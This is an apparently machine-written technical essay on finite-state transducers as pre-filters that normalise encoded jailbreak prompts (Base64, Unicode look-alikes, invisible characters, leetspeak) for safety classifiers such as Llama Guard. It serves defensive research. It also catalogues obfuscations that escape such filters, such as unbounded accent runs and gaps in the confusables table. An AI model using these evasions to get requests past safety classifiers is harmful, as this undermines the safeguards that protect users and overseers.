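# Text-normalisation transducers as a filter against encoded jailbreak prompts, and the obfuscations they cannot undo

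## Encoded prompts and finite-state transducers

A safety classifier is a model, or a set of rules, that labels a prompt safe or unsafe before the main language model answers it. Most production systems use separate models of this kind to check inputs and outputs, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026). Llama Guard, an open-weight classifier from Meta, is a well-known example. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines such a classifier as a function from the set of all prompts to the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The input is a string of characters, so spelling the same request differently creates a different input, which may get a different label.

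Base64 is a common way of writing arbitrary data in letters, digits and a few symbols. It turns the word "cat" into "Y2F0". A current language model can usually decode this, but a small classifier may not be able to, so the classifier could let an encoded harmful request through to the model. A pre-filter is a program that decodes the prompt before it reaches the classifier.

Good evidence supports the first half of this gap, the main model's ability to read encoded text. In a control test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash knew the encoding in advance and recovered 86, 87 and 87 of 87 plain Base64 messages, respectively. Models often need no hint. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (2026), the programming author Al Sweigart gave several chatbots a harmless request to reply with the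 name Christopher, written in ROT13, which shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all did so. Claude Opus 4.6 did not answer because its safety filter paused the chat. According to Anthropic's help page, Base64 strings and other encoded data can trigger the filter. A classifier can therefore also react to the appearance of encoded text, but it may then block harmless messages.

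Why the classifier fails is less clear. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful prompts in Base64, and neither blocked any. The classifiers may have failed to recover the text, or recovered it and returned "safe" anyway. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues looked for the harmful content in the classifiers' internal activations, but they could not get a reading they trusted for Base64. The general-purpose models underneath the two classifiers could not decode 12 and 14 of the 19 encodings tested at all, so inability to read the text is a likely cause in many cases. The difference matters a lot for retraining the classifier, since practice at giving verdicts will not help a model that cannot read the text. It matters less for building a pre-filter, because in both cases the classifier receives plain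 text, which its makers trained it on.

The main reason not to use a classifier that can read encoded text as well as the main model is the compute it would need. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a filter should take less compute to run than the model it protects, since otherwise one might as well use the filter as the model. A filter of equal power would also raise the question of how to check the filter itself. Yang and colleagues also attribute Llama Guard's weakness on encoded prompts to its training data, since Meta fine-tuned it on English prompts. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, classify encodings as "mismatched generalization", Wei and colleagues' earlier term for cases where a model's safety training doesn't cover all its abilities. With a separate classifier,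 the mismatch is between two models, because the classifier has the safety training but is less able than the main model to read encoded text.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is a decoding layer in front of Llama Guard. It consists of a Base64 decoder, a program that undoes fixed letter shifts, and a language detector that sends foreign text to Google's translation service. The translation service is a large model, whereas a Base64 decoder is a few lines of code. The finite-state transducer is a natural choice for testing how much of this decoding a very simple machine can do, because it needs a fixed amount of memory and people can prove things about it. D'Antoni and Veanes report in *The power of symbolic automata and transducers* that researchers have already used a related machine to prove that real implementations of Base64 encoders are correct.

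### Transducers

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string from left to right and then accepts or rejects it. A finite-state transducer also writes a second string as it reads. It is defined by its states, start states, final states and transitions. A transition (p, a, w, q) means that in state p the machine can read the character a, write the string w, which may be empty, and move to state q. A run begins in a start state and is accepted only if the machine is in a final state when the input ends.

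Here is a machine with two states that squeezes every run of spaces into a single space, a plausible small stage for a pre-filter. State T (for "text") is the start state. State S means that the last character was a space. Both states are final. In T, the machine copies any letter and stays in T; on a space it writes a space and moves to S. In S, it writes nothing on a further space and stays in S; on a letter it copies the letter and goes back to T. With a dot for each space, the run on "my··cat" goes like this:

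| State | Reads | Writes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | m | m | T |
| T | y | y | T |
| T | · | · | S |
| S | · | nothing | S |
| S | c | c | T |
| T | a | a | T |
| T | t | t | T |

The output is "my·cat". It would be the same with a thousand spaces in the middle, and the machine would need no more memory, because it only has to store whether the last character was a space. *Modular Descriptions of Regular Functions* (2019) gives the example of stripping comments from a LaTeX file, which works in much the same way, with states for being inside and outside a comment.

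A transducer can have several transitions for the same state and character. If it does, it is nondeterministic. It may take any of those transitions, and every run that ends in a final state gives a valid output, so one input can have many outputs. The set of all input-output pairs of a transducer is a **rational relation**. *The Equational Theory of Rational String-to-String Functions* (2026) gives the example of a machine that either copies or drops each letter, which relates "cat" to "cat", "ca", "ct", "at", the three single letters and the empty string.

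A **rational function** is a rational relation that gives each input at most one output. *The many facets of string transducers* (Muscholl and Puppis, 2019) shows that moving the last letter to the front, so that "cat" becomes "tca", is a rational function. The machine has to write the "t" before reading it, so it guesses. On the first letter, it guesses what the last letter will be, writes that guess, and starts copying the input. When it reaches the guessed letter, it may stop without copying it. If more input follows, or if the guessed letter never comes, the run fails and its output is discarded. For the 26 letters of the alphabet, this takes 28 states: a start state, one state per guess, and a final state.

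A **sequential transducer** is deterministic. It has one start state and at most one transition for each state and character, so it runs in a single pass. Muscholl and Puppis also let it write a final piece of output when the input ends (older texts call such a machine "subsequential"). It can therefore move the *first* letter of a word to the end, turning "cat" into "atc", by keeping the "c" in its state, copying the rest, and writing the "c" when the input ends.

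Every sequential transducer computes a rational function, but *Multi-Sequential Word Relations* (2015) points out that some rational functions are not sequential. Muscholl and Puppis give an exact test. Let d(u, v) be the number of letters left over in u and v together once one removes their longest common beginning. A rational function f is sequential exactly when there is a constant k such that

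d(f(u), f(v)) ≤ k · d(u, v)

for all inputs u and v on which f has an output. In other words, a small change near the end of the input may only change a small stretch near the end of the output. Moving the last letter to the front fails badly. Take any string of n letters and add either "a" or "b" at the end. The two inputs are at distance 2. The two outputs differ in their very first letter, so their distance is 2(n + 1), and no fixed k covers every n.

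A program can efficiently check whether a transducer ever produces two outputs for one input and whether the function it computes is sequential. An engineer can therefore draft a nondeterministic stage and then check whether a one-pass version exists.

### Three facts about finite memory

A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton accepts, such as the set of all strings that contain "cat". Most of what a finite-state normaliser can and cannot do follows from three standard facts.

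**Images and preimages of regular languages are regular.** The image of a language under a transducer is the set of outputs the transducer can produce from it, and the preimage is the set of inputs that can lead to outputs in it. To recognise the preimage, a joint machine runs the transducer alongside an automaton for the given set of outputs. It tracks the current state of each, and the automaton reads whatever the transducer writes. If the two have m and n states, the joint machine needs at most m · n. The same construction gives the image once the input and output of each transition are swapped. *Synchronizable functions on integers* (2022) lists this inversion among the operations that preserve rational relations.

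For example, an automaton needs seven states to find "my·cat" in a text, one for each number of characters matched so far, from zero to six. The space-squeezing machine has two states. So an automaton with at most fourteen states recognises every prompt that the squeezer turns into a text containing "my·cat", however many spaces the prompt has.

**An infinite regular language contains strings whose lengths form an arithmetic progression.** This follows from the pumping lemma. Suppose an automaton with n states accepts infinitely many strings. Only finitely many strings are shorter than n, so it accepts some string of length n or more. Reading that string takes at least n + 1 visits to states, counting the start, so the automaton visits some state twice. The text between those two visits leads from that state back to itself, so the automaton still accepts the string if that text is left out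 or repeated any number of times. If the text has k letters, each repetition adds k to the length. The strings of a's with lengths 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on therefore do not form a regular language, because the gaps between square numbers keep growing.

A deterministic machine with n states can distinguish at most n beginnings of a string, because its state is all it retains of what it has read. If two beginnings lead to the same state, the machine must treat every continuation the same way after both. Output it has already written does not help, since the machine cannot reread it. Muscholl and Puppis describe a version of this for sequential transducers that gives an exact count of the states needed. They put two beginnings in the same class if every continuation leads to the same *remaining* output, after removing the part that the beginning alone determines. The classes are the states of the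 smallest possible sequential transducer, and the function is sequential exactly when there are finitely many of them.

A nondeterministic machine may be in any of several states after the same beginning, so the idea applies to single runs. If two successful runs pass through the same state, swapping their endings from that state on gives two new successful runs.

The standard example of a language that is not regular is the set of strings aⁿbⁿ ("ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on), with as many b's as a's. The argument about lengths does not rule it out, since the lengths 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on form an arithmetic progression, but counting the possible beginnings of a string does. Suppose a deterministic automaton with n states accepted exactly these strings. Among the n + 1 beginnings "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on, two must lead to the same state, say i a's and j a's with i different from j. The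 automaton accepts i a's followed by i b's, so it also accepts j a's followed by i b's, which is not in the set. No nondeterministic automaton accepts exactly these strings either, because every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent.

### What it means to escape

Here, an obfuscation *escapes* finite-state normalisation if no finite-state transducer recovers the plain text for inputs of every length. Such an obfuscation may still be easy to undo with another kind of machine. For example, a program with a single counter can easily check aⁿbⁿ by counting up on each "a" and down on each "b".

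The impossibility result also assumes inputs of unlimited length, but real prompts have a limit. If no input is longer than N characters, a finite-state transducer can compute any function on those inputs. It can have a separate state for every possible string of up to N characters, so that its state records everything it has read and it writes the whole output at the end. Strictly speaking, then, no obfuscation of bounded length is beyond a finite-state transducer, but the number of states it needs matters in practice.

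Sometimes the number of states is modest. To recognise aⁿbⁿ for n up to 1,000, an automaton needs 2,001 states, plus one for rejected strings. A sequential transducer needs far more to move the last letter of a word to the front. It cannot write anything until the input ends, because the first letter of the output is the last letter of the input. It therefore needs a separate state for each beginning it might have to store. For words of at most eight letters over a 26-letter alphabet, that is more than 8.3 billion states, whereas the guessing machine needs only 28 for words of any length.

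## Case folding, Unicode normalisation and look-alike letters

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, usually written in hexadecimal after "U+", so that the letter "a" is U+0061. Version 18 came out on September 16, 2026 and has 172,808 characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026). Many of them are near-duplicates, so there are a great many ways to write "cat" that a person would read without noticing anything odd. Four stages of a pre-filter turn them back into plain letters:

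| Stage | Example input | Output | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case folding | CAT | cat | 1 |
| Compatibility decomposition | ｃａｔ (full-width letters) | cat | 1, if it does not sort accents |
| Removal of invisible characters | "cat" with a zero-width space after the c | cat | 1 |
| Look-alike mapping | сat (with a Cyrillic с) | cat | 1 |

A sequential transducer with one state is a lookup table. It replaces each character with the string listed for that character, regardless of what came earlier in the text. Unicode normalisation also includes sorting accents, which no finite-state transducer can do, however many states it has.

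### Case folding

Case folding maps characters that differ only in case to a single form, usually the lower-case one. It differs slightly from lower-casing. The Greek capital Σ has two lower-case forms, ς at the end of a word and σ elsewhere, so a program that lower-cases Greek has to check the neighbouring letters. Case folding maps all three to σ regardless of the neighbouring letters. The mappings are in CaseFolding.txt, one of the data files listed in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026).

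Some characters fold to more than one character. The German ß becomes "ss", so "Straße" and "STRASSE" both become "strasse". This needs no extra state, but it loses information, because "Maße" (dimensions) and "Masse" (mass) both become "masse".

Eight strings case-fold to "cat", since each letter can be upper or lower case. For "book" there are 24 rather than 16, because the Kelvin sign (U+212A), a separate character that looks like a K, also folds to "k".

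### Compatibility decomposition

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence between characters. Canonically equivalent strings represent the same character and should always look the same. For example, é can be encoded as the single code point U+00E9 or as an "e" followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301). Compatibility equivalence is weaker and allows equivalent strings to look different. It covers full-width letters, mathematical bold and italic letters, circled digits, superscripts and ligatures such as ﬁ.

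Unicode has four normalisation forms. NFD splits characters into their canonical parts, and NFKD (the K stands for "compatibility") also replaces compatibility characters with their plain equivalents. NFC and NFKC start with the same steps as NFD and NFKD respectively, then recombine letters and accents into single characters where possible. Only the two K forms turn the full-width "ｃａｔ" into "cat". All four leave ASCII text (basic English letters, digits and punctuation) unchanged.

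The splitting is recursive. The character ṩ (U+1E69) splits into ṣ and a dot above, and ṣ splits into "s" and a dot below. But there are finitely many characters, so a programmer can compute each one's full decomposition in advance and store it in a table. The transducer then needs only one state for the splitting, even though some outputs are long. For example, U+FDFA, a single character for an Arabic phrase of blessing, becomes 18 characters.

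The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because they can remove distinctions that carry meaning. For example, both forms turn 2⁵, which is 32, into "25", and a recipe's 1¼ cups into 11⁄4 cups. These errors do little harm in a pre-filter if the normalised text goes only to the classifier and the main model gets the original.

### Canonical ordering

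After splitting the characters, all four forms sort the accents. Every character has a *combining class*, a number from 0 to 254. Letters, digits and most other characters have class 0, and the Consortium calls them "starters". Starters stay in place, and the algorithm sorts the characters between them by class, from low to high, leaving characters of equal class in their original order.

Typing a mark above a letter before or after a mark below it makes no visible difference, so normalisation sorts the marks to give both orders the same string. But two marks above a letter stack, and their order decides which one is on top.

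The dot below (U+0323) has combining class 220 and the acute accent (U+0301) has 230, so normalisation reorders "q, acute, dot below" to "q, dot below, acute".

**Canonical ordering is not a rational function.** Suppose some finite-state transducer performed it. Consider all strings that consist of a "q" followed by n repetitions of the pair (acute, dot below), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. They form a regular language, since an automaton only has to check that the two marks alternate. Sorting turns each of these strings into

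q, then n dots below, then n acutes.

The image of a regular language under a finite-state transducer is regular, so the sorted strings would form a regular language. A deterministic automaton for that language, started in the state it reaches after "q", would accept exactly the strings of n dots followed by n acutes. This is the language aⁿbⁿ with different symbols, which no finite automaton accepts, so the transducer cannot exist.

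This also rules out nondeterministic transducers. The argument holds for all four normalisation forms, because Unicode has no single character for a "q" with either of these marks, so the recombining step in NFC and NFKC does not change the strings.

The problem also occurs in ordinary software that processes text as it arrives. The Consortium's example is a "2" followed by 10,000 umlauts, one dot below and a "3". The dot belongs directly after the "2", so a program has to look at all 10,003 characters before it can output the result, which is easy if its memory can grow.

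Recombining is easier than sorting, but a one-pass machine still cannot do it. NFKC leaves an "a" followed by n graves below (U+0316) unchanged, because Unicode has no single character for "a" with a grave below. If an acute is added at the end, the output becomes á followed by n graves below. The two inputs differ only by that final acute, but the outputs differ from the first character, so by Muscholl and Puppis's test the function is not sequential. If the accents are already in order, a nondeterministic transducer can recombine them by guessing, when it reads the "a", whether an acute will follow. A pre-filter can avoid recombining by stopping at NFKD.

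### Capping or deleting accents

The proof relies on runs of accents of unlimited length. The Consortium's Stream-Safe Text Format allows at most 30 non-starters in a row, counted after NFKD. To convert a text to this format, a program counts the non-starters in the current run. When the next character would bring the count above 30, the program inserts an invisible character called the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F) and restarts the count from zero. The joiner is a starter, so no accent can move past it. The program stores only the count, so a sequential transducer with 31 states can do this.

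If runs have at most 30 marks, a finite-state transducer can sort them, but the number of states it needs depends heavily on which marks are allowed. If the only marks are the acute and the dot below, 31 states are enough, because the transducer writes each dot immediately and its state only has to record the number of waiting acutes. If the grave accent, which has the same class as the acute, is also allowed, the state must record the order of the waiting acutes and graves, because a dot that belongs before them may still arrive. There are 2³⁰ − 1 possible sequences of up to 29 waiting marks, so the transducer needs more than a billion states for just three kinds of mark. Real software instead sorts the marks in a small buffer.

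A lower cap makes the finite-state version practical. Unicode Technical Standard 39, on security, suggests forbidding more than four nonspacing marks in a row as an optional check for spoofed text. Under that limit, the transducer holds at most three marks when it reads a dot, so the example with three kinds of accent needs only 15 states.

The simpler solution is to delete every mark with a combining class other than 0 straight after decomposition. Sorting only rearranges these marks, so the program can skip it if they are all going to be deleted. It then needs only a table that gives each character its full decomposition without the marks: é becomes "e", ṩ becomes "s" and a full-width "ａ" becomes "a". This takes one state and works for runs of any length.

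Deleting combining marks removes almost no meaning from English text ("résumé" becomes "resume"), but in other languages the marks often distinguish one word from another. Decomposition splits the Japanese syllable *ga* into *ka* and a voicing mark, so deleting the mark turns *kagi* (key) into *kaki* (persimmon). A classifier for Japanese prompts should therefore also receive the text with its marks in place.

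### Invisible characters

Unicode marks some characters as "default ignorable", which means software normally displays nothing for them. They include the zero-width space, the soft hyphen and the joiners that control how neighbouring letters connect. The stage deletes these characters and copies everything else. The preimage of "cat" is infinite, because any number of invisible characters can appear before, between and after the letters, but it is still a regular language.

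Deleting all zero-width characters is safe for English but not for every language. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), the previous edition of Technical Standard 39, gives a Persian example in which a zero-width non-joiner is the only difference between the words for "a letter" and "names". In Sinhala, removing a joiner from the name "Sri Lanka" changes the shape of its first word in a way readers would not accept.

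Variation selectors are invisible characters that specify which shape the character before them takes. With version 18, the Consortium recommended that software make improper uses of them visible, because research had shown that sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications. If a pre-filter deletes these sequences only from the classifier's copy of a prompt, the main model still receives them. Deleting every invisible character from both copies would damage the Persian. But ordinary text never has two variation selectors in a row, so the same kind of two-state machine that squeezes spaces can keep the first selector of each run and drop the rest from both copies.

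### Look-alike letters

Normalisation does nothing about a Cyrillic "с" in an English word, because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "c", which it is. Technical Standard 39 deals with this problem. Its main concern is identifiers such as user names and web addresses, where someone might register "pаypаl" with a Cyrillic "а" to impersonate the company. The standard comes with a data file, confusables.txt, that assigns many characters a *prototype*, a character or short string that looks the same. The procedure has four steps:

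1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Delete the default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, if the file has one.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The result is the *skeleton* of the text, and two strings count as confusable if they have the same skeleton. Text with Hebrew or Arabic letters first needs its characters put in the order in which a screen shows them. The replacement step is a lookup table with one state. Only the sorting inside NFD needs more than one state, and a pre-filter that deletes accents can skip that sorting.

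The table has to match letters by appearance rather than sound. The Cyrillic letter "р" stands for an r sound but looks like a Latin "p". Someone who writes the English word "scope" in Cyrillic letters, as "ѕсоре", chooses each letter for its shape, so replacing the letters by shape gives back "scope". A transliteration by sound, like the ones in passports, would produce something like "dzsore".

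For real Russian, transliteration by sound works better than the look-alike table. It turns "роса" (dew) into "rosa", while the table gives the meaningless "poca". Mapping only words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters would leave Russian words intact and catch the fake "pаypаl", but it would miss "ѕсоре", in which every letter is Cyrillic. The Unicode Consortium uses this word to show that checking for mixed scripts is not enough. It is safer to give the classifier both versions, although it then has to process more text.

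A skeleton is also the wrong input for a classifier. The Consortium writes that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". The developer paultendo explains in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* that the table maps the digit 0 to a capital O, the digit 1 to a small L, and "m" to "rn". The skeleton of "my 10 cats" is therefore "rny lO cats". This is fine for comparing two strings, since both go through the same table, but no classifier has trained on text like it.

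If the classifier is a list of forbidden phrases, the pre-filter can use the table to compute the skeletons of the phrases and the prompt, then search for the phrases' skeletons in the prompt's. If the classifier is a language model, the pre-filter needs an edited table that leaves ordinary English characters alone and maps only foreign look-alikes to them. Such a table is small, since by paultendo's count about 1,400 entries map a single character to a Latin letter.

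### Gaps in the look-alike table

The file had 6,565 entries before version 18, according to paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, but that count is out of date. Version 18 removes many lines and adds new pairs from a backlog of public suggestions, according to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*. The removed lines were for characters, such as the ohm sign, that NFD replaces before the program consults the table. A Consortium working group found in January 2026 that removing them does not change any result of the procedure. The additions do change results. For instance, the danda, a vertical stroke that ends sentences in Hindi, now has the same skeleton as the "|" on a keyboard.

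The table can catch "rn" written for "m" when it is used to compare words, but not when it is used to rewrite them. "Modem" and "modern" match because both have the skeleton "rnodern". This is a false match, since both are ordinary words, and paultendo reports that the chat server Ergo removes the entry for that reason. The table has no rule that rewrites "rn" as "m", and such a rule would spoil "modern", "burn" and "corner".

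Other pairs are missing altogether. Paultendo gives the example of "cl" for "d", which the file's format would allow, since it can match a single character with a sequence. The format can't directly match one sequence with another. The Consortium's example is the Tamil word *shri*, which has two spellings that look identical on some common platforms.

Some single look-alike characters have also not been listed yet. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo used a program to compare images of characters from many fonts. Of 426,509 pairs that were not in confusables.txt at the time, 793 scored at least 0.7 on a scale of image similarity. The score does not measure whether anyone would mistake one character for the other. A language model receives character numbers rather than shapes, so it may be unable to read some of these look-alikes.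 A more ordinary character, the Georgian letter ი (U+10D8), somewhat resembles an "o", and paultendo found that it was missing from version 17 of the table.

Some of the gaps in Unicode's confusables table follow from its purpose. It focuses on characters that Unicode allows in identifiers, and similarity is based on how they look in the fonts that operating systems use for menus and address bars. The relation is also transitive, so if X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, then X and Z count as confusable. This leads to some odd entries, such as treating the Turkish dotless ı as equal to "i" because the two look the same under an accent. The table and NFKC also map 31 characters differently, including the old long ſ, which becomes "s" under NFKC and "f" in the table.

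Normalisation is stable across Unicode versions, so a string has the same normal form in an old version and a new one if both contain all its characters. An old library only lacks data for characters added since its release. Skeletons, however, can change from one version to the next, so anyone who stores the skeletons of forbidden phrases has to recompute them after each update. More changes are coming, because the Unicode Consortium has decided to add more pairs of look-alike Chinese characters.

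## Leetspeak and other substitutions with several readings

Leetspeak replaces letters with digits and symbols, as in "b00k" for "book" or "c4t" for "cat". The replacement usually looks like the letter, but sometimes it stands for a sound. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) gives the examples "CHAT5", where the 5 looks like an S, and "d8ing", where the 8 is pronounced "eight" to make "dating".

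Case folding gives every character exactly one folded form, but in leetspeak "1" can stand for "i", "l" or the number one. An accurate mapping for leetspeak therefore pairs each text with all its possible readings. This mapping is a rational relation, and a nondeterministic transducer with one state can compute it.

If "0" can be a zero or the letter "o", then "b00k" has four readings: "b00k", "b0ok", "bo0k" and "book". A text with k such symbols has 2ᵏ readings, which is more than a billion for k = 30. But a program can store them all in a small graph. For "b00k" the graph has five nodes, one before each character and one at the end, and six arrows:

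| From node | To node | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | b |
| 2 | 3 | 0, o |
| 3 | 4 | 0, o |
| 4 | 5 | k |

Every path from node 1 to node 5 spells one reading. For 30 ambiguous symbols in a row, the graph needs only 31 nodes and 60 arrows.

A pre-filter can handle the ambiguity by fixing one reading for each symbol, using a dictionary to pick the most likely reading, or searching all the readings at once for banned patterns.

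### Fixing one reading per symbol

*thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting toxic messages in gaming chat. The system uses a fixed table to map 1 to i, 3 to e, 4 to a, 7 to t, and both 5 and the dollar sign to s. The table is a sequential transducer with one state, so it is as fast as case folding.

The table turns "c4t" into "cat", but it also turns "1st" into "ist", the price "$15" into "sis" and the line of code "x1 = 3" into "xi = e". This may not matter much in gaming chat, but people often send language models code and prices.

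It also misses some leetspeak. "He1p" becomes "heip" because the table always maps "1" to "i". Mapping "1" to "l" instead would fix "he1p" but break "1t". Neither choice works for "1s1and", where the first "1" is an "i" and the second is an "l".

### Choosing the cheapest reading

A weighted transducer has a number, or weight, on each transition. Mohri and Sproat (1996), in *An Efficient Compiler for Weighted Rewrite Rules*, interpret the weights as negative logarithms of probabilities. In their example from speech, a nasal sound becomes "m" before certain consonants 90% of the time and "n" 10% of the time, so the two transitions have weights −log 0.9 and −log 0.1. The probabilities of independent choices multiply, so their weights add along a path, and the path with the lowest total weight is the most probable.

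For leetspeak, one weighted machine assigns a penalty to each substitution and another assigns a penalty to each word, with smaller penalties for common words. Composing the two machines adds these penalties. The dictionary machine must also score words it does not contain. *Lexically Aware Semi-Supervised Learning for OCR Post-Correction* (2021), which corrects errors in scanned text, uses a separate state for unknown words and scores them with a model of common letter sequences.

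Each weight is the negative base-10 logarithm of a probability, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 has weight 4. In a small example with made-up weights, "ice" and "1st" are in the dictionary with weight 4 each, any other string has weight 2 per character, and reading a digit as a letter adds 1.

| Input | Reading | Word | Substitution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1ce | 1ce | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1ce | **ice** | 4 | 1 | **5** |
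| 1ce | lce | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 1st | **1st** | 4 | 0 | **4** |
| 1st | ist | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 1st | lst | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The machine corrects "1ce" to "ice" and leaves "1st" alone, which no fixed table can do.

A program can find the lowest-weight reading without listing them all. It combines the graph of readings with the dictionary machine, so that each node records a position in the text and a state of the dictionary. It then works from left to right and keeps only the lowest-weight path to each node. A higher-weight path to the same node cannot lead to a better result, because both paths have the same possible continuations. Finally, the program picks the final node with the lowest total weight and traces its path back to the start. The work grows with the number of arrows rather than the number of readings. According to the OpenFst Python documentation's *Labs 5*, that library's shortest-path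 operation can also return the n lowest-weight paths, which is useful if the classifier can check more than one reading.

A "1" can stand for "i" or "l", and the program may have to read more of the word to choose between them, as in "1ce" (ice) and "1ook" (look). If the model scores each dictionary word separately, the program never has to read past the end of the word. But sometimes the right reading depends on the rest of the sentence. *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization* (2022), which is about preparing text for speech synthesis, gives the example of a train that leaves "on 1/4". A transducer that ignores context may choose "one quarter" over "January fourth", so the system keeps several readings and uses a language model to score them in context. *Building Metadata Inference Using a Transducer Based Language Model* (Waterworth,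 2022) also combines a transducer with a language model.

When the reading of each digit depends on the whole message, an unweighted finite-state transducer may be unable to find the reading with the lowest penalty. Suppose a model must read either every digit in a message as a letter or none of them. It adds a penalty of 1 for each word like "c4t" left unchanged and 1 for each separate number like "7" turned into a letter, and it leaves the text unchanged if there is a tie. The model then turns "c4t" into "cat" only if the message has more words like "c4t" than separate numbers. A finite automaton can't compare two unlimited counts, which is also why it can't recognise aⁿbⁿ. The set of messages whose output contains "cat" is therefore not regular, but it would have to be if an unweighted finite-state transducer produced the output. A weighted transducer needs only a few states to represent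 the model, and the search for the lowest penalty succeeds because it stores running totals, which can grow with the text.

The weights also determine how cautious the normaliser is. The speech system sets a penalty of 100 for leaving a word unchanged and only about 1 for normalising a number or date, so that it expands all numbers and dates. *Hippocratic Abbreviation Expansion* (Roark and Sproat, 2014) argues for a "do no harm" approach to abbreviations, which makes few wrong expansions but leaves many abbreviations as they are. A pre-filter for prompts is probably closer to the abbreviation case, since most digits in ordinary prompts are meant as digits.

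### Spam filters and hidden Markov models

Spam filters faced the same problem more than twenty years ago. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (Lee and Ng, 2005) treated the letters of the intended text as hidden states and the characters in the email as the visible output. This model is much the same as a weighted transducer with a dictionary. Its dictionary had 45,475 words, stored as a tree, and the model had 110,919 states.

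Lee and Ng corrected 160 lines of spam by hand to train a model on which characters stand for which letters. They also gave it measures of how similar two characters look and sound, so that it could handle substitutions it had not seen. The model turned "gre4t pr1ces" into "great prices", and it could remove extra characters and repair spacing. On 606 new lines, it restored 796 of 849 obfuscated words.

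Many of the errors made by Lee and Ng's system involved words missing from its dictionary. For example, it changed "corvette" to "corbett" and "panasonic" to "pan sonic". Lee and Ng then added a model of letter pairs for unknown words, which fixed both examples and raised accuracy on all words from 94.5% to 95.6%. But the number of obfuscated words the system restored fell to 781, because it now accepted some misspellings as unknown words.

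The method was also slow, handling only 240 characters per second even when the program discarded unpromising paths early. According to a 2006 presentation on the website of Virus Bulletin, a security publication, this was too slow for company mail filters. *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation* (Lee, Jeong and Choi, 2007) reduced the number of states by grouping those with the same output probabilities. Weighted transducers are still used for text normalisation, as in *THA* (2026), which applies them to Khmer.

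### Searching all readings at once

If the classifier is a fixed list of banned patterns, one automaton can flag an input whenever any of its readings contains a pattern, because the preimage of a regular language under a finite-state transducer is regular. The pre-filter therefore doesn't need to choose a reading.

An automaton that recognises "book" needs five states. Combining it with the leetspeak transducer adds none, because the transducer has only one state. The combined machine accepts "b00k" because one of the string's four readings is "book". It needs no dictionary or weights, and the same method finds "island" in "1s1and".

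SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, has a plugin that lets rule writers use a tag for each letter in a pattern. The plugin replaces each tag with the set of characters that can stand for that letter. SpamAssassin's *ReplaceTags configuration* includes "1" in the sets for both I and L. The tag for M also accepts "rn", which is safer than rewriting "rn" as "m" because matching a pattern doesn't change the text.

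The drawback is false alarms, since every extra reading gives harmless text another chance to match. The file's set for A includes "o", so a rule for "cat" would also match "cot". A recogniser that accepts 4 for "a" and 7 for "t" finds "cat" in "C47", the name of a military transport plane. SpamAssassin lists exceptions for known false alarms. Its rule for the drug name Valium excludes "volturno", an Italian river, and "verifiquem", a Portuguese verb form.

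Asterisks create even more readings. If each one can stand for any letter, "b\*\*k" has 26² = 676 readings, including "book", "back" and "bank". *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) handles censored words with a list of toxic terms. Its normaliser looks for strings with the same length, first letter and last letter as a listed term, and with punctuation in place of letters in between, then writes out the full term. With "book" on the list, it would rewrite "b\*\*k" as "book" even if the writer meant "bank".

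### Inserted characters and repeated letters

People also disguise words by putting spaces or punctuation between the letters, as in "b o o k" or "b.o.o.k". A stage needs only one state to delete all spaces and punctuation, but this creates words that were not in the original text. "Music at noon" becomes "musicatnoon", which contains "cat".

Bitton and colleagues use a more careful rule. Their normaliser splits the text at spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word, ignoring those at either end. If the count is below a threshold, or the word looks like a web address, the normaliser leaves the word unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the extra punctuation with spaces and joins neighbouring single characters. This turns "b.o.o.k" first into "b o o k" and then into "book". It could also turn the network address 8.8.8.8 into 8888, and it would join "options A B C" into "options ABC".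 If someone spaces out a whole sentence, joining the letters loses the boundaries between words.

The threshold makes this stage a rational function that is not sequential. The correct output for the first full stop in a long word depends on how many more marks follow. A nondeterministic transducer can try each possible output, and an ordinary program can hold the word in memory.

Repeated letters, as in "caaaat", are ambiguous too, because English has many double letters. Reducing every run to one letter gives "cat", but it also turns "book" into "bok" and "good" into "god". If it applies to digits, it turns 1000 into 10. Allowing at most two letters in a row preserves "book" but leaves "caaaat" as "caat". When the pre-filter checks a prompt against a list of patterns, it can reduce the runs in both, but it then confuses "good" with "god". SpamAssassin's rules instead let each letter in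 a pattern match a run of the same letter, so the text doesn't have to change.

### Protecting ordinary text

Running these stages only on disguised text would help, but such text is hard to recognise. Lee and Ng trained a simple classifier to detect it from features such as the number of unknown words and the number of symbols inside words, and it was right only 70% of the time. Ordinary email also contains misspellings, emoticons and odd web addresses.

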